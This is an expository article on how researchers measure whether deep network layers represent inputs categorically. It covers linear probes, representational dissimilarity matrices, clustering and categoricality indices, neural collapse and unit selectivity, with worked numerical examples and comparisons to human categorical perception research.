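# Measuring whether deep network representations are categorical and task-efficient, and what the measures show about generalisation

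## What categorical and task-efficient representations are

A deep neural network is a chain of layers of simple numerical units. An input, such as a photograph, sets the activity of the units in the first layer. Each layer's activities then determine the next layer's, up to the last layer, which in a classifier has one unit for each class. A layer's *representation* of an input is the list of activities that the input produces in that layer. A layer with 512 units represents every photograph as 512 numbers, or a point in a 512-dimensional space.

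In an untrained network, the representations of dog and cat photographs are mixed together. After training on the labels, dogs tend to lie near other dogs, at least in the later layers. A representation is *categorical* to the extent that its geometry follows the categories in this way. It is *task-efficient* to the extent that it keeps what the task needs and little else. Psychologists have argued about the first idea since the 1950s, asking whether knowing a category changes how people perceive its members. Research on networks took much of its vocabulary, and some of its confusion, from that debate.

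### Distance and linear probes

Researchers mostly use two distances between representations. The Euclidean distance between **r** and **s** is the straight-line distance, √Σ(rᵢ − sᵢ)². The cosine distance is 1 − (**r**·**s**)/(|**r**||**s**|), which depends only on the angle between the vectors.

The choice of distance measure can change which images count as nearest neighbours, even with only two units. Suppose three images evoke the activities A = (3, 4), B = (6, 8) and C = (4, 3). The Euclidean distance from A is 5 to B and √2, about 1.41, to C, so C is A's nearest neighbour. The cosine distance from A is 0 to B, because B is the same pattern at twice the strength, and 1 − 24/25 = 0.04 to C, so B is nearest on that measure.

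Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, used the cosine distance to study image classifiers. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, computed both distances in six language models and reached the same main conclusion with each. The three images above show why this agreement needs checking in every experiment.

Distances describe how a layer arranges its inputs, and a *linear probe* tests whether a simple classifier can read the category from that arrangement. The researcher freezes the network, passes labelled inputs through it and records each input's representation **r** at one layer. A separate classifier then learns a weight for each unit, **w**, and a constant, b, and computes the score **w**·**r** + b. A positive score means one category and a negative score the other, so the probe divides the space with a single flat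 boundary. The researcher then tests the probe on inputs that were not used to fit it. The probe must be simple because a more powerful classifier could work out the category by itself, and its success would reveal little about the layer.

Cacioli fitted a probe of this kind to a language model's representations of the numbers 4 to 20, to separate numbers below 10 from the rest. The probe classified every number correctly at all the layers in his main analysis. This is weak evidence, because some flat cut will separate almost any labelling of seventeen points in a space of several thousand dimensions, so a perfect score on the points used for fitting is close to guaranteed. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. When Cacioli shifted the model's activity along the probe's direction, the model's confidence about which of two numbers was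 larger changed by 0.24 at layer 8 and by only 0.02 at layer 16.

### Categorical perception in people

In 1957, Liberman and colleagues asked whether listeners find it easier to tell apart two equally different sounds, measured acoustically, when they lie on opposite sides of a phoneme boundary than when they lie within one phoneme. (A phoneme is a speech sound that distinguishes words, as *b* and *d* distinguish *bad* from *dad*.) They synthesised a series of syllables from /ba/ to /da/ in even steps by varying the brief glide in one of the voice's resonant frequencies at the start of the syllable.

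Two tasks use such a series. In the *identification* task, the listener hears one sound and has to label it. Along the series, the share of "ba" answers stays high, drops steeply over a few steps and then stays low. In the *discrimination* task, usually run in early studies in a form called ABX, the listener hears two different sounds, A and B, and then a third, X, and has to say which of the two X matches. Someone who cannot hear the difference will be right half the time. Listeners did poorly on pairs within a phoneme and well on pairs that straddled the boundary, so discrimination peaked where the labels switched. That peak is the signature of *categorical perception*, which is better discrimination between items on either side of a category boundary than between equally distant items within a category. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal list later reports of it for musical intervals, for colours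 between blue and green, and for faces morphed from Kennedy to Clinton.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad explains categorical perception as a change in perceived similarity. Members of a category come to look or sound more alike (compression), and members of different categories less alike (separation). On his view, learning can cause this change. Pevtzow had people learn to sort textures in easy and hard versions of a task, and found the effect only among those who succeeded at the hard one, which suggests that perceived similarity changes when the task requires it. In *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model* (2018), Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues, including Harnad, applied the idea to networks, treating compression and separation as changes in the distances between hidden-layer representations. They say it is still unclear whether categorical perception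 is essential to categorising or a by-product of it.

### Does the peak show warped perception?

Best and Goldstone (2019), in *Bias to (and away from) the Extreme*, call perceptual warping the most popular explanation of these effects. McMurray (2022), in *The myth of categorical perception*, disputes this explanation in speech research, where the effect originated. He argues that the classic result is an artefact of the tasks, that listeners encode sound largely continuously, and that fifty years of work has produced little strong evidence for any form of the effect.

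The main culprit is memory. In an ABX trial the listener has to hold A and B in mind until X arrives. Apfelbaum, Kutlu and colleagues (2022), in *Don't force it! Gradient speech categorization calls for continuous categorization tasks*, review the evidence that the memory of a sound fades faster than the memory of its label, so that listeners fall back on comparing labels. Some arithmetic shows how far labels alone can go. Take a listener who retains nothing but a "ba" or "da" for each of the three sounds, matches X by label, and guesses when A and B got the same label. If this listener calls A "ba" with probability p and B "ba" with probability q, the expected share of correct answers is

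½ + ½(p − q)².

For two sounds inside the category, with p = 0.95 and q = 0.90, the predicted accuracy is 50.1%, which is about chance. For a pair across the boundary, with p = 0.90 and q = 0.10, it is 82%. A full-sized peak can therefore appear at the boundary even if the listener's hearing is equally sensitive along the whole series.

If this is right, the peak should shrink as the memory load falls, and it does. Apfelbaum and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schouten and colleagues (2003) tested the same sounds in several discrimination tasks. In the task with the lightest memory load, discrimination was good and unrelated to the phoneme boundary, while longer gaps between sounds made performance more categorical. Roberson and colleagues (2009) showed colours side by side, so participants didn't have to remember them, and the peak disappeared.

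Eye movements also show that within-category detail survives. *Moving away from deficiency models* describes a study that used a range of sounds from *beach* to *peach*, made by varying voice onset time, the delay before the vocal cords start to vibrate. Listeners looked more at the picture of a peach when the delay was 10 milliseconds than when it was 0, even on trials where they then clicked on the beach.

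Viviani, Binda and Borsato (2007) point out in *Categorical perception of newly learned faces* that, contrary to frequent claims, nothing about categorical perception follows directly from the identification curve either. A forced choice between two labels can produce a steep curve from a gradual impression. This is why a stricter test, which Cacioli attributes to McMurray, requires observed discrimination to *exceed* what the identification answers predict.

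This test differs from the traditional criterion. *Neural Decoding Reveals Concurrent Phonemic and Subphonemic Representations of Speech Across Tasks* describes that criterion as counting perception as categorical when identification predicts discrimination, on the assumption that listeners have only the category to go on. If listeners discriminated better than predicted everywhere, including within categories, that would show only that they kept the acoustic detail. Better discrimination than predicted would support warping only if the excess were concentrated at the boundary.

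The memory problem doesn't arise with a network, because a researcher can measure the distance between two representations directly. The strict test is harder to apply to networks. Cacioli planned to use it but had to give up, because most of his models showed no clean identification boundary and the four capable ones answered at least 99.9% of the discrimination questions correctly, which left no room for a peak.

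Another old objection does carry over. Hary and Massaro note that results consistent with categorical perception also appear when the stimulus series has a break, where a smooth change in one physical quantity produces a fairly abrupt change in what people hear. Written numbers have such a break between 9 and 10, where a second digit appears. Cacioli found extra distance between representations at that point, but none at the boundary between hot and cold temperatures, where the words change but the format of the numbers doesn't. A stretched space in a network may therefore come from the input format, without any category learning.

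### Readable, clustered, stretched

People who call a layer "categorical" tend to conflate three properties. The first is that a probe can read out the category. The second is that the representations cluster, so that distances within a category are smaller than distances between categories. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's categoricality index measures this clustering. The third is that the space is stretched at the category boundary, so that a step of fixed size in the input moves the representation further there than elsewhere. Only the third property corresponds to the peak in human discrimination.

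A probe can classify every input correctly from a layer that does not group inputs by category, even if the layer has only two units. For example, eight sounds could lie at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a series from /ba/ to /da/, with a soft and a loud version at each position and the category boundary between positions 2 and 3. The first unit's activity equals the position, and the second unit's is 0 for soft sounds and 10 for loud ones. A probe with weight 1 on the first unit, weight 0 on the second and a constant of −2.5 classifies all eight sounds correctly. But the layer groups the sounds by loudness, so the average Euclidean distance is 7.02 between sounds of the same category and 6.11 between sounds of different categories. The layer also doesn't stretch the series at the boundary, because the step across it has length 1, like every other step.

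Two changes to this layer produce the other cases. One removes loudness from the representation, and the other opens a gap at the boundary, so that the first unit takes the values 1, 2, 4 and 5. A linear probe can decode the category perfectly from every version in the table.

| What the layer encodes | Mean distance within categories | Mean distance between categories | Step inside a category | Step across the boundary |
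|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even positions, loudness | 7.02 | 6.11 | 1 | 1 |
| Even positions, no loudness | 0.67 | 2.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Gap at the boundary, loudness | 7.02 | 6.73 | 1 | 2 |
| Gap at the boundary, no loudness | 0.67 | 3.00 | 1 | 2 |

The pattern in the second row is worth watching for in published results. Distances between categories are three times those within, which looks like good clustering, but this only reflects how much further apart /ba/ and /da/ sounds start out along the series. The definition of categorical perception therefore requires comparing *equally distant* items. The third row has the stretch without the clustering, because differences in loudness still outweigh all the others.

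Real networks show similar splits. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal find that convolutional layers, whose units each respond to a small patch of the image, contain category information but are less categorical than dense layers, whose units each take input from the whole previous layer. Cacioli gave his models made-up words such as "glorp" and "blicket" and told them the order the words came in. In one small model, Phi-3.5-mini, the distances between the words followed that order almost perfectly at the best layer (a rank correlation of 0.97). There was almost no warping, since adding an extra jump at a category boundary improved the fit by only 0.007 on average, compared with 0.087 for actual numbers at the step from 9 to 10.

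### Task efficiency

In the table, the rows without loudness are more efficient for telling /ba/ from /da/ because they keep everything that task needs and use one fewer unit. The same reasoning applies along the series. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal explain that a good code for classification should be fine-grained near a boundary, where a small shift in the stimulus can change the answer, and may be coarse farther away, where the classifier doesn't need the stimulus's exact identity.

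All of this holds for one task. Granato, Cartoni and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating unsupervised and reinforcement learning in human categorical perception*, built a model that sorts 64 images, one for each combination of four shapes, four colours and four sizes. The model sorts by colour in some runs and by shape or size in others. For sorting by colour, a perfectly efficient representation needs just four distinct points, one per colour. That representation is useless for sorting by shape because the layer has discarded the shape information in the images. A red circle and a red square evoke identical activity, so a probe can only guess among the four shapes, which gives 25% correct.

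Granato and colleagues kept to a single rule within each run, so this loss is inferred from the set-up rather than shown by their data. They did find that discarding too much information can hurt performance even on the current task. Their model learned partly from the statistics of the images, with no feedback, and partly from rewards for correct sorting. It did best with a balance of the two, and its representations then kept regularities of the images as well as the features that mattered for the response. With reward alone, it learned slowly at first and levelled off at a lower score. The model is small and brain-inspired, and large image classifiers learn by other means, so the result shows only that the narrowest representation need not be the best one.

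Human listeners do not seem to use the narrowest representation either. McMurray holds that they preserve fine detail because it makes their processing more flexible, and Apfelbaum and colleagues cite evidence that this detail helps people revise a wrong first guess about a word. *Longitudinal Changes in the Structure of Speech Categorization Across School Age Years* reports that children's speech categories become more gradient with age, whereas one would expect them to become less gradient if development aimed to discard everything but the phoneme.

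### Three kinds of generalisation

A network trained to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats may discard detail that this task doesn't need. Whether that hurts its performance depends on the inputs or tasks it is given later.

A network trained on photographs of dogs and cats may be tested on *unseen examples of the trained classes*, which are new photographs of dogs and cats taken in the same way. This is the ordinary test of a classifier, and the data are in-distribution. Compression within each category does no harm here as long as the network represents new dogs similarly to the dogs it was trained on.

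The network may instead meet *altered images of the trained classes*, such as dogs and cats in fog, out of focus or drawn in pencil. The classes are the same and the network's own output layer still gives the answer, but the data are out-of-distribution in appearance. A stretched boundary can protect against a disturbance inside the layer, but not against a change that moves the input itself across the boundary. In the example with the eight sounds, if a disturbance inside the layer adds 0.7 to the first unit's activity for the sound at position 2, the activity becomes 2.7. Without the gap, this crosses the cut at 2.5. With the gap, the cut is at 3, so the sound stays on its own side. But if the disturbance shifts the sound itself to position 2.7 before it reaches the network, the sound is already on the wrong side of the boundary, and the stretched layer gives it an activity of 3.4.

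Finally, someone may want to use the network for *classes absent from its training*. The output layer has no unit for them, so the researcher freezes the representation and trains a new probe on labelled examples of the new classes. A foggy dog may be misclassified because it falls on the wrong side of the old cut, even though the layer still contains the information needed to classify it. An error on a new class can instead mean that training removed the relevant detail, which no new cut can recover. Foxes and wolves might separate well on muzzle features that also distinguish cats from dogs. Beagles and dalmatians differ largely in their coats, and learning to treat all dogs alike does not require the network to preserve that difference.

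## Measuring how tightly a layer groups inputs by category

A network that treats all dogs alike places their representations close together. To check this, a researcher needs labelled images, a measure of distance and a rule for combining the distances into one score. Researchers use several such rules, and the same layer can score well on one and badly on another.

### A table of distances

The analysis usually starts with a *representational dissimilarity matrix* (RDM), an N × N table of the distances between the layer's representations of each pair of N inputs. The matrix is symmetric and its diagonal is zero, which leaves N(N − 1)/2 distances to analyse.

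In a small example, a layer has a single unit. Three images of class A produce activities of 0, 1 and 4, and three images of class B produce activities of 6, 7 and 10. The distance between two images is the difference between their activities.

| | A: 0 | A: 1 | A: 4 | B: 6 | B: 7 | B: 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| A: 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| A: 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
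| B: 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B: 7 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B: 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Six of the 15 distances are between images of the same class, and the other nine are between images of different classes. Real tables are far larger. *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues, 2020) used 1,000 test images, 100 from each class of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as birds, cats and cars. This gives 499,500 distances per layer, including 49,500 between images of the same class.

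*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) compares two such tables, and neuroscientists use it to compare brain activity with computer models. According to *Representational geometry*, RSA is attractive because it compares distances, so researchers do not have to work out which neuron corresponds to which unit of a network. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score for comparing two networks, has the same advantage. To test a layer for categories, researchers compare its RDM with a *model matrix*, which holds 0 for every pair from the same category and 1 for every pair from different categories.

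The comparison is usually a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the entries. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend this because they do not want to assume a linear relationship between the distances in a model and those in the data. For models with many equal entries they prefer a version called Kendall's τ_A. To compute it, take every pair of entries in the RDM and look up the same two entries in the model matrix. Count the pairs that both tables order the same way, subtract those that they order in opposite ways, and divide by the number of all pairs:

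τ_A = (same order − opposite order) / all pairs.

The example's 15 distances form 105 pairs. In 46 of them a within-class distance is smaller than a between-class distance, as the model predicts, and in 6 it is larger, so τ_A = (46 − 6)/105, or 0.38. The other 53 pairs are ties in at least one of the tables. Ties count only in the denominator, so a model matrix of zeros and ones cannot reach a τ_A of 1. Its maximum here is 54/105, or 0.51.

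Nili and colleagues accept the low ceiling because other correlation coefficients tend to score crude category models too highly. They simulated brain data with a main division between animate and inanimate objects, a smaller cluster of faces, and further detail within the categories. With τ_A, the true model ranked first and a category model without that detail ranked second.

The correlation also has to be higher than chance would produce. One standard test shuffles the stimulus labels many times and recomputes the correlation each time. This test has little power with six images because there are only ten ways to split them into two groups of three. Even a layer that grouped the images perfectly would get the same correlation in about one shuffle in ten.

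A layer's match with a model matrix can weaken without the layer losing the information. Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines*, trained networks without labels on pictures of dot clouds. They compared a network's RDM with graded model matrices, one for the number of dots and others for features such as the area the cloud spans. After one pass through the pictures, τ_A was 0.51 for number and 0.69 for spanned area. After 200 passes, they had fallen to 0.33 and 0.30, but a linear classifier using the networks' representations had become better at judging which of two clouds had more dots. Number also tends to vary with features such as the total perimeter of the dots, so one layer can match several model matrices at once, and a match with one of them does not identify what the layer encodes.

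### Averages and whole distributions

Mehrer and colleagues reduce the RDM to two averages. Their *category clustering index* is

CCI = (across − within) / (across + within),

where "across" is the mean distance between inputs of different categories and "within" the mean distance between inputs of the same category. In the example these are 6 and 2.67, so the index is 0.38. (That it equals τ_A here is a coincidence.) The index is zero when the two averages are equal, and it reaches 1 only when all the inputs of a category share one representation.

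They used it to study *dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. They trained ten networks at each of nine dropout levels, from 0 to 80% of units. The index in the next-to-last layer rose with the dropout level, but accuracy on test images improved only at moderate levels, so the most tightly clustered networks were not the most accurate.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal object that the average within-class and between-class distances give too little information. Suppose a layer represents four inputs, two per class, with both within-class distances equal to 2 and all four between-class distances equal to 4. In another layer, the within-class distances are 1 and 3, and the between-class distances are 3, 3, 5 and 5. The clustering index is 1/3 for both layers, but in the second, two inputs at a distance of 3 could be from the same class or different classes.

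Their own *categoricality index* compares the full distributions. Let W(d) be the share of within-category distances that are no larger than d, and B(d) the same share for between-category distances. The index is the largest gap between the two,

max over d of |W(d) − B(d)|,

which statisticians call the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. It gives the two layers just described 1 and 0.5. In the six-image example the gap is widest at d = 4. All six within-class distances are 4 or less, but only two of the nine between-class distances are, so the index is 1 − 2/9 = 7/9, about 0.78.

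The categoricality index and τ_A depend only on the order of the distances. Squaring every distance in the example leaves both unchanged but raises the clustering index from 0.38 to 0.66, so clustering indices are hard to compare between studies that use different distance measures. But the categoricality index has no sign, so it would also be high in a layer where inputs of the *same* category lay unusually far apart. It therefore helps to check the average distances as well.

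For each layer, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal draw 1,000 random pairs of images from the same category and 1,000 from different categories, using only images the network did not train on. With samples of that size, the index averages about 0.04 even when the two distributions are identical, so differences of a few hundredths between layers mean little.

### Categoricality rises with depth

They computed the index at each hidden layer of three networks, before and after training. Two of the networks learned MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits. One of these two was a *multi-layer perceptron*, a network made only of dense layers, with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. After training, all three networks showed the effect of the categories, and the index increased from each layer to the next.

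The other MNIST network had four convolutional layers followed by a dense layer of 128 units. Its first convolutional layer scored no higher than the same layer in an untrained network, which suggests that it had learned features too general to favour any digit. The index rose with depth and was highest in the dense layer.

The largest network was VGG16, a 2014 image classifier with 16 layers of weights, trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. With random weights, its index was flat across all layers. After training, the index was still close to this baseline in the early convolutional layers, somewhat higher in the middle ones, much higher in the last ones, and highest in the final two dense layers.

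The untrained baseline is essential because some categoricality is present before any learning, since two handwritten 7s share more pixels than a 7 and a 0. Only the difference between the trained and untrained curves can be attributed to training.

Dropout is a possible confound, since the MNIST networks used more dropout in their deeper layers. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal therefore repeated the experiment without it, and the index still rose with depth, though slightly less steeply.

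The finding that dense layers are more categorical than convolutional ones is less secure. In VGG16 and in the convolutional MNIST network, the dense layers come last, so depth alone could explain the difference. The perceptron offers a better comparison because even its first layer scored higher than the convolutional layers of the MNIST network, but these two networks also differ in width. The difference could also arise because convolutional layers keep separate activities for each part of the image. A dog on the left and the same dog on the right can then evoke patterns that lie far apart, even if the layer detects the same features in both. Averaging each feature over the whole image before computing the distances would help distinguish these explanations.

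All three networks are small or old by current standards. The rise with depth is a consistent result for classifiers of that generation, but it needs checking in newer designs.

### Neural collapse

The most extreme form of clustering appears in the last layer before the output, when training continues after the network already classifies its training images correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured it by training 480 models from three families of networks on seven image collections. They call this late stage the terminal phase. During it, the training error stays near zero while the loss, the quantity that training minimises, continues to fall. They call four changes that happen together *neural collapse*.

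Let **h** be an image's last-layer representation, **μ**_c the mean representation of class c, **μ**_G the mean over all classes, and C the number of classes. The within-class covariance matrix Σ_W is the average of (**h** − **μ**_c)(**h** − **μ**_c)ᵀ over all images, and the between-class covariance matrix Σ_B is the average of (**μ**_c − **μ**_G)(**μ**_c − **μ**_G)ᵀ over the classes. In a layer with one unit, both are ordinary variances.

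In NC1, or variability collapse, the within-class covariance Σ_W shrinks towards zero. The layer's representations of all the training images in a class converge on the class mean, however different the images look.

In NC2, the vectors from **μ**_G to the class means become equal in length, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1). This is the largest angle that C vectors can have if every pair is separated by the same angle. With two classes the vectors point in opposite directions, with three their tips form an equilateral triangle, and with ten the angle is about 96°. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame.

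The output layer computes a score **w**_c·**h** + b_c for each class c. In NC3, each weight vector **w**_c comes to point in the same direction as the centred mean of class c.

Under NC4, the network's decision rule simplifies to picking the class whose mean is nearest to **h**. This follows from the other properties if the constants b_c favour no class. With **h** and **μ**_c measured from the global mean, the squared distance |**h** − **μ**_c|² equals |**h**|² − 2**h**·**μ**_c + |**μ**_c|². The first term is the same for every class and, by NC2, so is the last. The class with the nearest mean therefore has the largest **h**·**μ**_c and, by NC3, the highest score.

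The usual single-number measure of NC1 is

tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)/C.

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Σ_B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Σ_B, which inverts Σ_B along the directions in which the class means differ and is zero along all others. A lower score means tighter classes. In the six-image example, the class means are 1.67 and 7.67, each 3 away from the overall mean, so Σ_B is 9. The squared deviations within the classes average 2.89, so the score is 2.89/(9 × 2), or about 0.16.

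Now suppose further training moves class A to 0, 0.5 and 1, and class B to 9, 9.5 and 10. The largest within-class distance is 1 and the smallest between-class distance is 8, so the categoricality index is 1. NC1 is about 0.004. If class B then moves to 99, 99.5 and 100, NC1 falls to about 0.00003, but the categoricality index stays at 1 because it cannot rise once the two sets of distances no longer overlap. The categoricality index is therefore more useful for comparing early and middle layers, and NC1 for following the last layer late in training.

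Authors do not all compute NC1 in the same way. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, divide the total within-class variance by the total between-class variance, tr(Σ_W)/tr(Σ_B). With one unit and two classes, this merely doubles the score. With more units the two formulas can disagree badly, as they do for the two-unit layer that encodes positions on the series from /ba/ to /da/ together with loudness:

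| Layer | τ_A | Clustering index | Categoricality index | tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)/C | tr(Σ_W)/tr(Σ_B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 4 and 6, 7, 10 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 and 9, 9.5, 10 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Even positions, loudness | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 25.25 |

The loudness layer looks tighter than the first layer on the pseudoinverse version of NC1, but about eighty times looser on the ratio of total variances. The two class means differ only in position, so the pseudoinverse version ignores variation in loudness, while the ratio includes it. The pseudoinverse version can therefore show whether variation within a class blurs the differences between the class means, but the ratio is needed to show whether that variation has disappeared.

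### Collapse on training images and on new images

Papyan and colleagues computed these measures on the networks' training images. Hui and colleagues repeated the measurements on test images. In a ResNet18 (a common type of network, described below) trained on CIFAR-10, the representations of the training images collapsed but those of the test images did not. Enlarging the training set made the test images cluster more tightly and the training images less tightly.

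Hui and colleagues also explain why complete collapse on test images is unrealistic. If every new image landed exactly on the mean of its correct class, the representation would be enough to give the best possible answer. Since the definition of collapse covers training sets of any size, this would have to hold even for a network trained on ten images. They consider a weaker version too, in which each new image lands on some class mean, possibly a wrong one. This is possible in principle, but they did not find it in their experiments either.

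This difference probably explains part of a disagreement in the literature. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* concludes that evidence from the layers inspected so far, in networks and in the visual cortex, does not support neural collapse, because the cloud of representations for each class keeps a measurable shape. But a layer can show collapse on training images and still produce such clouds on new images. For the same reason, an NC1 score from training images and a categoricality index from held-out images measure different things, even when both come from the same layer.

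Hui and colleagues report preliminary evidence that collapse also occurs before the last layer. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) cites later studies that found it to varying degrees in the last several layers. Its experiments link stronger collapse to worse performance on classes absent from training.

### Does training favour collapse?

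Theorists first studied this question in the *unconstrained features model*, a simplified setting that treats the last-layer representations as variables that training can set freely. Collapse is the best solution in this model. Critics replied that real networks have to compute their representations from images, and that some arrangements may need larger weights than others. Larger weights matter because training usually adds a *regularisation* penalty to the loss, λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, where λ sets the penalty's strength.

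Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) answer the objection for two modern designs in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*. A *residual network*, or ResNet, is a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. A *transformer*, the design behind most current language models, is also built this way, but it has attention layers too, which combine information from different positions in the input. They prove that, with enough blocks, such a network can move its representations anywhere while incurring almost no penalty on its weights.

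An example with a single number illustrates the main idea. Suppose a network of L blocks has to turn an input of 1 into e, about 2.718, and each block multiplies its input by 1 + x. Setting x = 1/L does this almost exactly when L is large, because (1 + 1/L)ᴸ approaches e. The sum of the squared weights is L × (1/L)², or 1/L, which is 0.1 for ten blocks and 0.01 for a hundred. Spreading a change over many small steps makes the penalty tiny, so in a very deep network it no longer prevents the arrangement that is optimal in the simplified model.

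From this, Súkeník and colleagues derive that every global optimum, meaning every setting of the weights that minimises the penalised loss, is close to collapse. The remaining distance shrinks roughly as 1/√L, where L is the depth, so quadrupling the depth roughly halves it. The theorem assumes equally large classes, normalisation layers between blocks, one of two standard loss functions, and no identical training inputs with different labels. Text prediction breaks the last condition, because the same opening words can continue in many ways, and collapse is not expected there.

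The most restrictive assumption behind the result with a constant λ is that each block has only one layer of weights, whereas many real networks use two. In the one-number example, each two-layer block multiplies by 1 + x², with each layer contributing a factor of x, so x has to be 1/√L and the sum of the squared weights is no longer negligible. For such networks, Súkeník and colleagues prove collapse only if the regularisation of all layers except the last weakens as depth grows. With constant regularisation, some datasets prevent full collapse, and it is an open problem what the optimum looks like instead.

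A theorem about global optima also doesn't show whether ordinary training finds them. The paper tests this with networks of 2 to 34 blocks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and film reviews, using five random starts for each setting. Collapse increased with depth, as predicted. For the film reviews, the results include only the runs that converged. The networks were also narrow, with 64 units per layer, and trained for 5,000 passes through the data, so the experiments don't show how far collapse goes in large networks with ordinary training schedules.

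### Selectivity of single units

An older approach measures how selectively individual units respond to categories. A common *class selectivity* index is (m − r)/(m + r), where m is a unit's mean activity for the class that activates it most and r is its mean activity for all other classes. A unit that responds only to dogs scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0.

A layer can separate two classes well even when each of its units is only weakly selective. Suppose each unit has a mean activity of 1.1 for dogs and 0.9 for cats, with random variation of standard deviation 1. Its selectivity is 0.1, and a classifier that uses this unit alone is right 54% of the time. If the layer has 100 such units and they vary independently, a classifier that uses all of them is right 84% of the time, and with 400 units it is right 98% of the time. Removing any single unit would barely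 change the accuracy of these larger classifiers.

Recordings from monkeys show the same discrepancy. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal describe work by Freedman and colleagues (2003), who compared each neuron's responses to pairs of images from the same category and from different categories. They found stronger category effects in the prefrontal cortex than in the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area. The same team later analysed whole populations of neurons and found more category information in the visual area than the single-neuron measure had suggested.

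To test a unit's importance directly, researchers ablate it (switch it off) and measure how much accuracy falls. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that a unit's class selectivity was a poor predictor of the loss in overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed this but also measured accuracy for each class. Removing one unit could greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes while barely changing overall accuracy, and selectivity helped predict those class-specific losses. Averaging accuracy over many classes can therefore hide the effect of removing a selective unit.

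### Distance, images and the level of the category

Scores also depend on choices that papers often mention only in their methods sections, such as the distance measure. *THINGSvision*, which presents a software package for extracting activities from networks, lists four options for an RDM: Euclidean, cosine, correlation and a Gaussian function of the pairwise distances. Suppose three images of class A evoke the patterns (1, 0), (2, 0) and (10, 0), and three of class B evoke (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 10). With the cosine distance, the categoricality index is 1, because this distance depends only on a pattern's direction, and each class has its own direction. With the Euclidean distance, the index is 5/9, about 0.56, because a weak and a strong pattern of the same class are further apart than two weak patterns of different classes.

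Cosine distances can be very small in networks whose units cannot have negative activity, which are very common, because all the representations lie in one corner of the space. For example, the the patterns (10, 11) and (11, 10) are only 0.005 apart, but after subtracting their mean they point in opposite directions and the distance is 2, the largest possible. Mehrer and colleagues subtracted the mean over all test images when they compared RDMs from networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and the RDMs became somewhat more alike. The choice of distance had a larger effect. In the last layer, the RDMs of two such networks shared 44% of their variance on average with the correlation distance and 74% with the Euclidean distance.

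The choice of images affects the result because some categories are easier to tell apart than others. Imagine a one-unit layer that places two dogs at 0 and 1, two cats at 4 and 5, two cars at 20 and 21, and two lorries at 24 and 25. The clustering index is 0.87 for all eight images but 0.60 for the dogs and cats alone, although their positions are the same. The same problem arises with ImageNet. More than a hundred of its 1,000 classes are dog breeds, yet only about one in 70 randomly drawn pairs of different classes consists of two breeds. A high categoricality index for VGG16 is therefore very weak evidence that the network separates beagles from dalmatians.

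The level of the category can change the result even more. If the same eight images are labelled only "animal" or "vehicle", the clustering index is 0.74, because the distance between a dog and a cat now counts as within-category. In a fully collapsed network, all class means are equally far apart (NC2), so a beagle is as far from a dalmatian as from a lorry. If such a network has learned five classes of animals and five of vehicles, its categoricality index is 1 when scored on the ten classes but only about 0.2 when scored on animals against vehicles. The second score is low because only about one in five pairs of animals belongs to the same class and has distance zero, while the remaining pairs are exactly as far apart as an animal and a vehicle.

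## Testing vision networks for categorical perception

Clustering scores pool pairs of images from all over each category, so they cannot show whether a layer stretches the space at the boundary itself. To test for that, researchers borrow the design of the speech experiments. They make a series of images that runs from one category to another, and distances between representations take the place of a listener's discrimination answers. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal proceed as follows:

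1. Train a network to classify, and pick two test images from different classes, such as a 4 and a 9.
2. Build a series of images that changes gradually from one to the other.
3. Pass each image through the network, with dropout and other noise switched off, and record every layer's activities.
4. In each layer, compute the distance between each image's representation and the next one's.
5. Record the probability that the output layer gives to each class, and find where the two probabilities cross.

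A layer shows categorical perception if its distances peak near that crossing. The peak need not fall exactly on it, because the most sensitive point can lie slightly to one side of the boundary when one category is more variable than the other.

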